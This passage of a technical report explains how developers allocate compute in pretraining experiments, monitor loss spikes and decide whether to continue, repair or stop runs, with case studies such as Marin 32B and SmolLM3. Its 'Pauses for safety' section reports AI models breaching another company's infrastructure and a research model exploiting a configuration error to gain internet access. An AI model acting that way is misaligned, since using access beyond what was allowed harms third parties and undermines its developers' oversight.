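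This is strong evidence for models with up to 1 billion parameters, the largest in the study. The mathematical proof covers only a much simpler kind of model. At a tiny learning rate, the ranking depends mainly on how similar each dataset is to the validation text, so a badly chosen validation set could mislead the developer even more than usual. Every run in the study used each document only once, whereas full runs often repeat documents.

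### When the full run repeats its data

Good data is scarce, so developers often use it more than once. Beam was pretrained on its code an average of 2.3 times and on its science and technical material 2.1 times. A small model trained on the same mixture would use only part of each source and repeat none of it. A model learns less from a text each time it is repeated, so the small experiment will make small, high-quality sources look more useful than they would be in the large run.

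*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error can be. The researchers mixed web text with 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles and measured loss on similar articles. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% Wikipedia, or about 4.8 passes through the articles. In runs with a sixteenth of the tokens, where 15% Wikipedia would mean only 0.3 passes, the best mixture was 100% Wikipedia.

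The remedy is to shrink the sources along with the run. If a run of T tokens gives a share h to a source with n tokens, the number of passes is

T × h / n

Dividing both T and n by 16 leaves this unchanged. With the articles cut in this way, the short runs gave a mixture within 10 percentage points of the best one. Without the cut, similar accuracy required runs of at least two lengths. Together, one run at each length used 19% of the full number of tokens, and trying several mixtures at each length multiplies that number. Cutting the articles failed for models with 30 million parameters, which needed about 24 passes over the articles to learn from them and had too little text left after the cut.

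Reflection AI used the same idea on Beam's ladder and called it data-limited subsampling. Beam's full run made 2.3 passes over 3.6 trillion unique tokens of code. A model with 6 billion active parameters, trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, would use about 2.2 trillion tokens of code, less than one pass. Cutting the available code to about 0.94 trillion tokens gives the smaller model 2.3 passes too. Changes that help only when fresh data is plentiful then lose their advantage on the ladder, as they would in the full run.

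The best number of passes can depend on model size, so matching the number of passes is not enough to find it. Zhou and colleagues varied only the length of training, whereas Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, varied model size. They gave 80% of the training tokens to a specialised source of 100 million tokens, so more passes also meant a longer run. On a collection of mathematical text and code, 16 passes gave a slightly lower loss than 8 in a 50-million-parameter model. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss 0.52 lower than 16 and used half the compute. A second experiment with six new seeds gave almost the same result.

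Wang and Kanamori therefore recommend using small models to choose a shortlist. For each of seven repetition counts, they extrapolated the trend from models with 35 to 80 million parameters, then kept the three most promising counts. For both medical papers and legal cases, the shortlist included the count that turned out best at 520 million parameters. Training only the shortlist at that size would have cut compute by about 66%, even counting the compute for the small runs. Shortlisting the three counts that did best at 80 million parameters, without extrapolating, gave clearly worse results.

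These models all used the same learning rate regardless of size, so poor settings may explain part of the reversal. The direction also depends on experimental design. Wang and Kanamori cite another 2026 study, by Li and colleagues, in which larger models did best with slightly more repetition when the number of tokens per parameter stayed constant, as it does on Beam's ladder. A developer that plans to repeat a source many times should test several repetition counts on its largest rung, using the full run's rule for training length.

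## Dividing a fixed compute budget among competing candidates

Many choices in model development resemble Wang and Kanamori's choice of a repetition count. The developer has a fixed compute budget that is too small to train every candidate fully, and partial runs, which use less compute, only approximate the results of full ones. Researchers who tune hyperparameters have studied this problem for years, and their algorithms specify how much compute to give each candidate and when to drop it.

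### Fidelities and slot machines

A fidelity is a level of accuracy at which a developer can test a candidate. Training for less time, on less data or with a smaller model lowers the fidelity and the compute required. *BOHB* (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018) uses f(x) for the true performance of candidate x and f̃(x, b) for the approximation obtained with budget b. The approximation typically improves as b grows, and it equals f(x) at the maximum budget.

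Statisticians call dividing a budget among competing candidates a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). Each candidate is an arm, and pulling it means training that candidate for one more unit of compute. A gambler wants to win as much as possible along the way, but in the best-arm version of the problem, the player is judged only on which arm they name as best after using up the budget.

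In the standard bandit problem, every pull of an arm gives an independent result around a fixed average, so we can use ordinary statistics to calculate how many pulls are enough. Training runs don't behave like this. In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) assume only that each candidate's loss approaches some final value at an unknown rate. Under this assumption, partial results can never prove that a candidate is the best or rule one out.

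If we knew how fast the losses approach their final values, we could test whether a ranking is reliable. Let γ(t) be the furthest that any candidate's loss after t units of training can be from its final value. The ranking of two candidates is certain to be right once γ(t) is less than half the gap between their final losses. If γ(t) = 1/t, a gap of 0.04 takes just over 50 units to detect, and a gap of 0.01 takes just over 200. These figures are for the worst case, since curves that fall in parallel are in the right order from the start.

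### Successive halving

Karnin and colleagues published successive halving in 2013 for the standard bandit problem, and Jamieson and Talwalkar showed that it also suits training runs. It gives every candidate a little training, drops the worst half and repeats until one is left. Many versions keep a third instead of a half. With 81 candidates, the rounds are:

| Candidates | Total training for each | Compute if each round restarts | Compute if runs resume |
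| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 81 | 1 unit | 81 | 81 |
| 27 | 3 units | 81 | 54 |
| 9 | 9 units | 81 | 54 |
| 3 | 27 units | 81 | 54 |
| 1 | 81 units | 81 | 54 |
| Total | | 405 | 297 |

Training all 81 candidates fully would take 6,561 units, 16 times as much as the version that restarts and 22 times as much as the version that resumes from checkpoints (saved copies of partly trained models). Both versions save compute by training easily rejected candidates only briefly. A developer that trained all candidates equally would have to give each one enough compute to tell the closest two apart.

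A developer can resume a candidate's earlier run only if the rounds differ in training time rather than model size, since a larger model normally has to start from scratch. Resuming also requires a suitable learning-rate schedule. If the rate falls almost to zero by the end of a short test, as Beam's did by the end of pretraining, the model has almost stopped learning when the developer decides to extend the run.

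### How early to cut

The developer still has to decide how to start. A fixed budget can pay for many candidates with very short first runs or for a few with longer ones, and the better choice depends on how soon good candidates stand out. Hyperband avoids the guess by running successive halving several times with different starting points, which it calls brackets. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, give this schedule for a maximum of 81 units:

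| First cut after | Candidates at the start | Candidates trained fully | Compute if each round restarts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit | 81 | 1 | 405 |
| 3 units | 27 | 1 | 324 |
| 9 units | 9 | 1 | 243 |
| 27 units | 6 | 2 | 324 |
| No cut | 5 | 5 | 405 |
| Total | 128 | 10 | 1,701 |

Hyperband splits compute among several brackets, which differ in how early they start cutting candidates. In 70 trials with a small image classifier, the bracket that first cut after 3 units of training did best, and Hyperband did nearly as well without anyone having to pick that bracket in advance. On three larger image tasks, Hyperband was over 20 times faster than random search, which trains every candidate fully. But on two of the three, repeating only the most aggressive bracket was faster still, because the other brackets waste compute when early cuts are safe.

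Hyperband samples its candidates at random, without using the results of earlier ones. BOHB keeps Hyperband's schedule but uses earlier results to choose new candidates. It models the distribution of settings among good runs and among bad runs, then proposes settings that are much more typical of the good ones. It fits this model to results from the largest budget that has enough of them, so results from long runs eventually replace those from short runs, which can be misleading.

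BOHB still draws a fixed share of its candidates at random, which limits the damage when small-budget evaluations are misleading. In the worst case, it is slower than random search by a factor equal to the number of brackets divided by that share. With five brackets and a third of the candidates random, the factor is 15. Falkner and colleagues observed no slowdown close to this in practice. When they tuned small neural networks, BOHB matched Hyperband's final result 100 times faster. In an artificial test with 64 variables, however, it fell behind methods that used only full evaluations, because its small-budget evaluations were too noisy to help.

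### Forecasting how a run will end

Successive halving ranks candidates by their current loss. Freeze-thaw methods forecast each candidate's final loss instead, and can pause a run and return to it later. The original method comes from Swersky, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*. It keeps a basket of ten partly trained models and three new ones, and repeats three steps:

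1. Forecast the final loss of every model in the basket, with a margin of uncertainty.
2. Estimate how much one more step of training on each model would reveal about which will end up best.
3. Train the most informative one for that step, add the result to the record and rebuild the basket.

The forecasts assume that loss decays roughly exponentially towards a final value. Later methods learn the shape of training curves from examples. *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) uses a forecasting model that does not need to be refitted as new results arrive.

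Most of these searches end when the budget runs out. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that ends them sooner, when no single step of training has an expected improvement greater than its cost. This resembles comparing a test's value with its cost, but it is based on only the next step. Suppose each step costs 1 unit. The first can't improve the best result, but it will reveal whether the second would improve it by 6 units, which has a 50% chance. The rule stops before the first step, even though taking it, and continuing only if the news is good, has an expected value of −1 + 0.5 × (6 − 1) = 1.5 units.

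Vu and colleagues compared the rule with a version that also checks two steps ahead before stopping. On three collections of recorded training curves, the simple rule was usually about as good when training took a lot of compute. Looking further ahead helped on two of the three when training took little compute.

### How a slow starter loses

All these methods assume that early results are a good guide to final ones. *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), a survey, lists this as BOHB's only limitation and says that BOHB may be slower than a search without small budgets if results from those budgets aren't representative of full ones. The hypothetical losses below show what happens when early results are a poor guide.

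| Training | Quick starter | Slow starter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit | 3.60 | 4.05 |
| 3 units | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| 9 units | 3.20 | 3.25 |
| 27 units | 3.12 | 3.08 |
| 81 units | 3.07 | 2.98 |

If the other 79 candidates resemble the quick starter, successive halving drops the slow starter after one unit, a false stop that goes undetected in the search. Hyperband gives only 11 of its 128 candidates at least 27 units before any cut. If 1 in 81 random candidates is such a slow starter, there is about a 13% chance that those 11 include one. Hyperband is therefore good protection when slow starters are common, but it will usually miss a rare one.

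Forecasting the final losses can prevent the developer from dropping the slow starter if the forecast assumes the right kind of curve. These losses follow the formula c + a/√t, and fitting that formula to the first few results would show that the slow starter is better. Fitting a simple exponential decay to the losses at 3, 6 and 9 units would predict final losses of 3.16 for the quick starter and 3.18 for the slow one, so the developer would still drop the slow starter. Swersky and colleagues combine many rates of decay, which makes their forecasts more flexible than a single exponential.

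### Successive halving with language models

When every candidate gets the same compute, a small language model completes more training steps than a large one, so its loss falls sooner but also levels off sooner. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2026) tested successive halving on the recorded training curves of 90 language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Ranking candidates by forecast loss instead of current loss gave a better final model. In trials where plain halving missed the best candidate, the improvement averaged up to 2.84%, or about 0.09 in loss.

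Both versions also produced fairly accurate scaling laws, in one case with 98.7% less compute than training all 20 candidates fully. But that budget was far too small for finding the best model. It was only about a quarter of the compute needed to train one average candidate fully, so the lowest loss either version reached was about 0.6 to 0.7 above what full training would have achieved.

### Staged promotion in small pretraining runs

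Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions*, took 12 recipes for very small language models through a series of gates. All 12 trained for 5 minutes and then for 10. Nine repeated the 10-minute test with a new seed, four went on to 60 minutes and three to 12 hours. Each test ran on two machines with different chips. The table ranks the three finalists at each stage by their average loss across the runs:

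| Finalist | Parameters | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 12 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference recipe | 50.3 million | 9th of 12 | 4th of 9 | 1st of 4 | 1st of 3 |
| Comparison recipe | 39.8 million | 10th of 12 | 7th of 9 | 2nd of 4 | 2nd of 3 |
| Cheaper recipe | 33.0 million | 1st of 12 | 1st of 9 | 3rd of 4 | 3rd of 3 |

Keeping only the best third at either 5 or 10 minutes would have eliminated the two recipes that finished on top. They survived because Chavarro Polania had decided in advance to keep both. The reference recipe had already won an earlier study, so this experiment shows how to avoid losing a known good recipe, and finding an unknown one would be harder.

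The acceptance rules were also fixed before the 12-hour results came in. The comparison recipe had to stay within 0.010 bits per byte of the reference in every run, and the lower-compute recipe within 0.020 on average. Both missed their limits, with gaps of 0.023 and 0.033 respectively, so the planned extension to 24 hours was not run.

The 12-hour stage took 144 of the 169.2 chip-hours. Taking all nine recipes from the repeated 10-minute test to 12 hours would have taken 432 chip-hours. Chavarro Polania notes that this comparison covers only compute and does not show that the dropped recipes would have lost. The final ranking also matches the order of model size, so the winner may have had more capacity rather than better settings. New seeds at each stage may explain some of the changes in rank, and the 12-hour stage had only two seeds. The study did not run Hyperband or BOHB on the same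 recipes, so it can't show whether hand-written gates work better or worse than an algorithm.

### Choosing experiments to fit a scaling law

A developer can also divide its budget to improve a forecast instead of to find a winner. *Spend Less, Fit Better*, by Li and colleagues, does this when the form of the scaling law is already known:

1. Run some of the cheapest experiments, about 2.5 for each constant in the formula.
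2. Fit the formula from many starting points, and keep several different sets of constants that fit well.
3. For each experiment not yet run, estimate how much its result would reduce the uncertainty of the forecast at large scale.
4. Divide that reduction by the experiment's cost raised to the power 0.4, run the experiment with the highest score and refit.

An experiment that uses ten times as much compute as another must therefore reduce uncertainty about 2.5 times as much to get the same score. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that very different curves can fit the same small runs. Step 2 addresses this problem by identifying experiments whose results would show which of the curves is wrong.

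The researchers tested it on 65 scaling laws in eight groups. The table gives R² for forecasts of the largest runs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting their average.

| What the law describes | Share of compute used | Random choice | Li and colleagues' method | All experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary size | 10% | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Limited data | 10% | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
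| Mixture of experts | 10% | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Learning rate and batch size | 10% | −0.33 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Data mixture | 50% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Using every experiment often gave a worse forecast, because the formula was only approximately right and the many small runs pulled the fit away from the large ones. Fitting only the half of the experiments that used the most compute averaged 0.61 over the eight groups, compared with 0.79 for the method. An older statistical criterion that uses a single best fit averaged 0.77 with the same compute, so most of the gain came from choosing experiments by their effect on the forecast, rather than from the method's particular way of doing so.

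Even the best selection predicted learning rate and batch size poorly. The method is less reliable if the formula is badly wrong or if performance changes abruptly beyond the range of the small runs. Someone also has to supply the formula, whereas *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents that must both find the formula and choose the experiments.

### Why full runs are a harder case

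Successive halving saves the most compute when there are many candidates and most are poor. If a developer has only three recipes left, it could train each for a third of the full length and then finish training only the best. That takes as much compute as 1.67 full runs instead of 3, which is still 67% more than training a single recipe chosen at the start. One pass of Hyperband takes as much compute as 21 full runs, and Li and colleagues recommend repeating it indefinitely. Falkner and colleagues' largest demonstration of BOHB, on an image classifier with 8.5 million parameters, used as much compute as almost 57 full runs.

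The algorithms also treat candidates as separate arms and return one winner. A developer with ten promising changes wants to adopt every one that helps, and some may help much less once others are in place, as more precise arithmetic did in ScaleRL. Treating each combination as its own arm would solve this in principle, but every added change doubles the number of arms.

The most serious difference is that a developer can't test any candidate at full scale before choosing. A hyperparameter search ends with fully trained models, so its finalists can be compared directly. BOHB relies on such results to correct what it learned from small budgets. On a scaling ladder, even the most accurate test is much smaller than the full run. If the ranking changes above the top rung, the tests won't reveal it, however the developer divides the budget, and there may be no compute for a second attempt.

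These methods are much better suited to the lower rungs, where a developer may have hundreds of learning rates or data mixtures to compare and can repeat a search that goes wrong. Even there, the developer should protect candidates that have a known reason to start slowly. An early cut based on current scores could have removed the larger batches and longer answers whose benefits appeared late in Khatri and colleagues' RL experiments. Chavarro Polania's solution, a guaranteed place at the next gate, would use little compute if only a few candidates received it.

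## Starting, changing, pausing or stopping a full run

Even after the ladder has settled the recipe, a full run can fail for mundane reasons, such as an old copy of a dataset or a chip that rounds numbers differently. Developers run a last round of checks before committing the whole cluster. Over the weeks or months after launch, they keep deciding whether to leave the run alone or to change, pause or stop it.

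### The launch check

Before launch, a careful team writes down the loss that the ladder predicts, freezes the data and evaluations, and tests the exact code at small scale.

A written forecast gives the team a standard for judging the run, and publishing it beforehand prevents anyone from adjusting it later. Marin, a project that develops language models in public, published a predicted loss of 2.252 before training a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion active parameters. The finished run achieved a lower loss (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). A run can also beat its forecast because validation text leaked into the training data. Reflection AI removed any such overlap from Beam's training data.

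The data check has to cover the files the run will read. In an earlier Marin run, the team had changed its software to leave out a file of test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the cluster still held an older copy that included them. The same run shows why a team should decide in advance how to evaluate the model. On GSM8K, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model with one standard prompt format, but its score looked much more reasonable with another. A team that picked the format after seeing both results could have reported whichever it preferred.

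For the rehearsal, Reflection ran Beam's final configuration at reduced scale and compared the loss, the time per step and the peak memory with its estimates. If every step took 5% longer than planned, a four-week run would take over a day longer. Reflection also froze the code for the whole run, packaged all the software in one image, used the same image for every job and relaunch, and made one person responsible for each launch. It tested new chips and new low-level code on the scaling ladder, like any other change to the recipe.

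### What engineers watch

The loss varies from batch to batch, so engineers need a definition of an abnormal value. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, scores each step by

z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here m is the median loss over the preceding 1% of training, and MAD is the median distance of those losses from m. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the losses follow a normal distribution. A loss spike begins when z exceeds 5. With a median of 0.90 and a MAD of 0.008, a loss above about 0.96 would mark the start of a spike.

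The live monitor for the family's flagship, which has 375 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active, used a simpler rule. It rolled the run back if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and went above 1.2 at least once. Such fixed thresholds need resetting whenever the normal loss changes. When the flagship switched to a new data mixture after 7.05 trillion of its 15.1 trillion tokens, its average loss went from 0.88 to 1.10. The two figures aren't comparable because the text was different.

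Engineers also watch the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the adjustment computed from a batch. On the flagship, each standard deviation that the norm rose over the preceding ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike. The norm 11 to 100 steps beforehand did not measurably help predict one. Ten steps is too little notice for a person to act on, and the K2 team suspects that the rise is part of the spike itself.

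Engineers can test a checkpoint on benchmarks or resume training from it. Reflection saved one every 250 steps, so returning to the latest checkpoint meant repeating at most about 0.05% of Beam's pretraining. Engineers can also compare training loss with loss on held-out text to tell whether the model is damaged or the data has changed. Late in the Marin run, the training loss shifted and never returned to its old path, but the held-out loss did not change. The team concluded that the order of the data had caused the shift.

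### Waiting, rolling back or changing something

Many spikes need no response. Half of those in the first phase of the K2 flagship's training lasted four steps or fewer. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model of biological sequences and structures, compares checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and finds no meaningful damage. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on an earlier generation of Ling models, warns that longer spikes can reduce benchmark scores almost to the level of random guessing. The Ling team's software skipped the affected update, returned the data to the queue at random and lowered the learning rate if the spike continued.

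An older remedy is to roll back to an earlier checkpoint. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's engineers saw roughly 20 loss spikes while training the largest, 540-billion-parameter PaLM model. They returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it. The developers of OPT, Meta's open language model, instead lowered the learning rate before restarting.

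Skipping data may only postpone loss spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports an experiment in which spikes returned even after every batch with an unusually high loss was skipped and an earlier optimizer state was restored. Spikes also recurred in the K2 flagship run, where the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. Engineers resumed from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. After a rollback to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without a spike, then began to spike again a few hundred steps later. A particular batch can apparently set off a spike only when the model and optimizer are already in a fragile state. Unlike skipping the batch, rolling back further changes that state.

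Rollbacks waste fairly little compute if they are rare. The flagship needed 40, and the deepest discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens, which is 0.9% of the run. A run with few early spikes may still have many later. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the vast majority of spikes in the institute's previous model came in the first 40% of training. In the newer runs that kept the learning rate at its peak, that share was only 43 to 67%, and the K2 team thinks the constant rate is the likely reason.

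When a model's design is unstable, neither waiting nor rolling back is enough. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a chemistry model whose loss never recovered on its own after a spike. Its developers could not trace the fault to particular data, and fixed it by moving the normalization layers and changing an optimizer setting. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) records no loss spikes in a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens. That model used the Muon optimizer, extra normalization and several other measures, so we can't tell from this run which of them mattered.

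### Comparing a run with smaller ones

A fault that slows learning without causing a spike is harder to see, because the loss keeps falling. Bergsma and colleagues detect such faults by comparing the shapes of loss curves. They divide each model's loss by its final loss and plot the result against the fraction of training completed. Curves from models of different sizes then nearly coincide, or "collapse", if the models share a learning-rate schedule, a number of tokens per parameter and a value of

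τ = B / (η × λ × D)

where B is the number of tokens per batch, η the peak learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of tokens. With AdamW, the parameters behave like a running average of past updates, and τ is roughly the fraction of the run that this average covers.

The final loss of an unfinished run is unknown, so the researchers estimate it by choosing the value that best aligns the large model's curve with the small one's between 25% and 50% of training. Suppose the small model's loss was 1.08 times its final value at the halfway point and 1.04 times at 70%. If the large model's loss is 2.16 halfway, its final loss should be 2.00, and its loss at 70% should be 2.08. A loss of 2.11 at 70% would be 0.03 too high, even though it would look healthy on an ordinary plot because it had fallen from 2.16.

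A fault in Bergsma and colleagues' 1.8-billion-parameter run was not visible in the raw loss until near the end. When they compared the run with a 500-million-parameter model, they saw that the trouble had started about 60% of the way through training, just when the job had restarted on a different allocation of chips. They therefore stopped suspecting late repetition in the data, and found a numerical error in the loss calculation that appeared only when each chip processed certain batch sizes. They fixed the error and restarted from before the divergence, and the new loss curve closely followed the smaller model's.

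The K2 team found nearly identical normalized curves for four models with about 4 to 32 billion active parameters, each trained on 22 trillion tokens. The models ranged from about 680 to 5,800 tokens per parameter, so Bergsma and colleagues' conditions may be stricter than necessary for very long runs. The plot may also be too coarse to show small differences.

A run can depart from the reference without being faulty. In Bergsma and colleagues' longest runs, the larger models' training loss drifted below the reference near the end, although held-out loss continued as expected. A close match also can't show that the recipe was the best one, as with GPT-4's loss forecast.

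### Marin's 32-billion-parameter run

Marin documented almost every decision in its 32-billion-parameter run, which Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) summarises as the story of "a long summer". Google published that account in December 2025. The run went through these stages:

| Stage | Steps | Tokens | Kept in the final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original design | 0 to 80,000 | 2.679 trillion | Yes |
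| Rescue attempts | About 2,000, from step 80,000 | About 0.02 trillion | No |
| Changed attention | 80,000 to 160,000 | 2.684 trillion | Yes |
| First cooldown | 160,000 to 192,000 | 1.074 trillion | No |
| Second cooldown | 160,000 to 192,000 | 1.074 trillion | Yes |

The Marin team started with a design like Llama 3's and the data recipe from its own 8-billion-parameter model. When spare chips ran short, it moved the run to different hardware twice, at steps 18,500 and 21,010. The loss spiked more often than in the smaller model but recovered quickly each time. This reassured the team, as did the model's large lead over the project's other models at equal compute, though it was trained on different data and with much larger batches.

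Engineers tried to stabilize the run without changing its design. At about step 56,400, they cut the maximum gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2. At about step 72,200, they began shrinking any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average, and they also tried skipping such updates. These measures may have reduced the spikes but did not stop them. The team also accidentally switched off the limit on updates for several thousand steps before step 80,000, which may have made the instability worse.

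By step 80,000 the spikes had become unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimizer's state gave a few thousand stable steps. Switching to Muon without fully retuning the settings delayed the next spike a little, but then the loss began to climb.

The team next added QK-Norm, which keeps attention scores from growing too large by normalizing the vectors that attention compares. They loaded the existing parameters into the new design instead of starting again. The loss jumped at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens (about 300 steps), and the spikes disappeared.

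Marin had considered QK-Norm before launch but left it out because the 8-billion-parameter model and a trial run at 70 billion had both been stable without it. Even a stable trial at a larger size did not guarantee that the full run would be stable. A safeguard that adds little overhead can be worth including when a failure would be expensive, even if no test has shown a need for it.

The last stage, the cooldown, lowers the learning rate and adds higher-quality data. The first attempt included the leaked GSM8K questions, which made the model worse at the usual version of the test because it had learned a different format. The data was also badly shuffled, so neighbouring batches contained related text. The team went back to step 160,000, replaced the mathematics data and improved the shuffling. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, the score on the coding test HumanEval from 29.3 to 42.7,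 and the average over 19 tests from 63.0 to 65.2. Altogether the project discarded about 1.09 trillion tokens of training, or 17% of the 6.437 trillion used to train the final model.

### When to stop

Compute already used can't be recovered, so the team should compare its options by what each will produce, minus the compute still needed and the value lost to any delay. Existing parameters matter only because they can reduce the compute needed for the rest of the work, as they did when Marin changed its attention design.

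Suppose a run is 60% complete when engineers find a flaw. As before, one unit is 1% of the full run's cost. The flawed model would be worth 150 units and a sound one 200. Engineers could return to a checkpoint at 50% and try a repair with a 70% chance of working, or restart with a recipe they know is sound. Each percentage point of training they repeat delays the release, which costs half a unit.

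| Option | Expected worth of the model | Compute still needed | Cost of delay | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finish the run as it is | 150 | 40 | 0 | 110 |
| Return to 50% and repair | 185 | 50 | 5 | 130 |
| Restart from the beginning | 200 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repair is the best option, and would remain so at any chance of success above 30%. The table excludes the 60 units already spent. Stopping is worth zero because the value assigned to the remaining compute already reflects what it could achieve elsewhere.

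Without a repair option, restarting would be better than finishing when engineers found the flaw in the first third of the run, and finishing would be better after that. Whether to stop depends on what the model is still worth. If a competitor's release cut the value of a flawed model to 30 units and a sound one to 50, continuing in any form would lose money, even with only 40% of the run left.

The team could also try the repair briefly before relying on it. If 2 units of training reliably showed whether it worked, and the team returned to the original run if the repair failed, the expected value would rise from 130 to about 134. Marin's rescue attempts were trials of this kind and used about 0.3% as many tokens as the final model.

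Teams often continue anyway, sometimes for good reasons. A nearly finished run needs little more compute, the replacement may not be ready, and a flawed model may still be good enough to release. The evidence is also often ambiguous. Outsiders who saw Marin's early spikes gave assessments ranging from "doomed" to acceptable. But teams also continue because stopping would make the earlier spending look wasted, or because they have promised a release date and don't want to announce a failure. A team can reduce that pressure by writing down its stopping conditions before launch, as Chavarro Polania did for much smaller runs.

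### Pauses for safety

The calculation above includes only the developer's gains and losses. A model that can break into other companies' computers may also harm people outside the developer, and a developer that ignores this harm will continue runs too often.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's infrastructure during an internal test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which included pausing RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI published that account on August 18, its largest planned RL run was still on hold because the company first wanted more evidence from smaller runs about the models' behaviour and its safeguards. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors, which leaves less compute for other work.

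A separate restriction began on August 7, after early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the RL work it analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by about 2%.

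A developer therefore loses much less from such a pause than it would if the chips sat idle. It loses the difference in value between the planned work and the next most useful work, plus whatever it loses from the delay. Because the compute goes to other work, pausing one model may hardly slow the company's research as a whole. A policy meant to slow AI development would have to cover how the freed compute is used, as OpenAI suggests.

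Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in the article, welcomed the pauses but wanted predictable and verifiable limits across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

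OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on October 24 that training had resumed. By then, OpenAI's agents were doing a large share of its coding and experiments, but the company had said in September that people still decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

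## Runs that failed, were restarted or disappointed

A large training run can end badly because of a fault in the software or data, or because the recipe was a poor choice. It can also go as forecast and still produce a model worth less than expected. Open projects have explained several of their faults in detail, but outsiders know about the most expensive disappointments mostly from journalists, rival analysts and a few interviews.

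### The seeding fault in SmolLM3

Before training SmolLM3, Hugging Face tested every change in architecture and data from its previous model, SmolLM2, in some cases at the final model's size. The full run still had four problems.

Within hours of launch, training slowed sharply because the 24-terabyte dataset had overfilled the shared storage. Engineers moved the data to each machine's own disks, but the slowdowns continued. They traced these to the data loader (the program that feeds text to the model), which built an index that grew with the number of training steps. The replacement loader read long documents straight through, so one low-quality code file could fill a whole batch, and the loss became noisy.

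Short tests had missed the slowdowns because they used less data and fewer steps. But Hugging Face later reproduced the loader's fault on a single machine by setting the step count to about 3 million instead of 32,000. A brief trial on eight chips with the full run's settings would have revealed the fault before launch.

The fourth problem forced the restart. After two days and about 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was scoring lower on benchmarks than SmolLM2 had at the same point in training, although SmolLM3 was larger and had better data. Its loss was still falling and looked normal, so the team noticed the problem only because it was running benchmarks during training and had kept SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints for comparison.

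The cause was a fault in the tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's parameters across several chips. Each copy of SmolLM3 needed two chips, and the software gave both the same random seed. The starting values in the two halves were therefore correlated instead of independent, and the model learned less efficiently. SmolLM2 had fitted on one chip, so the fault did not affect it.

The 3-billion-parameter ablations also used tensor parallelism, and their results had seemed sensible. A fault that harms both sides of an ablation equally can leave the comparison looking normal. To find this fault, the team had to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without tensor parallelism. They did this within a day of noticing the gap, partly because they had already tested nearly everything else.

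That test would have been worth running before launch if 45 billion tokens were enough to show the gap and the chance of a fault was above about 2%. Judging by Hugging Face's usual ablations, two such runs of 45 billion tokens each would take about 1,000 chip-hours, whereas the restart and debugging took 46,080. The chance of a fault seems likely to have been higher than 2%, because the software had never trained a large model.

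Restarting was an easier decision. It meant losing a trillion tokens of training, 9% of the planned run, and Hugging Face expected that continuing would produce a model no better than SmolLM2 with almost twice the training compute.

### Other faults in code and data

In 2022, Meta released the logbook for OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion parameters. It is an early public record of a troubled training run. Engineers on call wrote it as machines failed and the run had to restart. They did not yet know how the run would end, so the logbook lacks the hindsight that shapes most technical reports.

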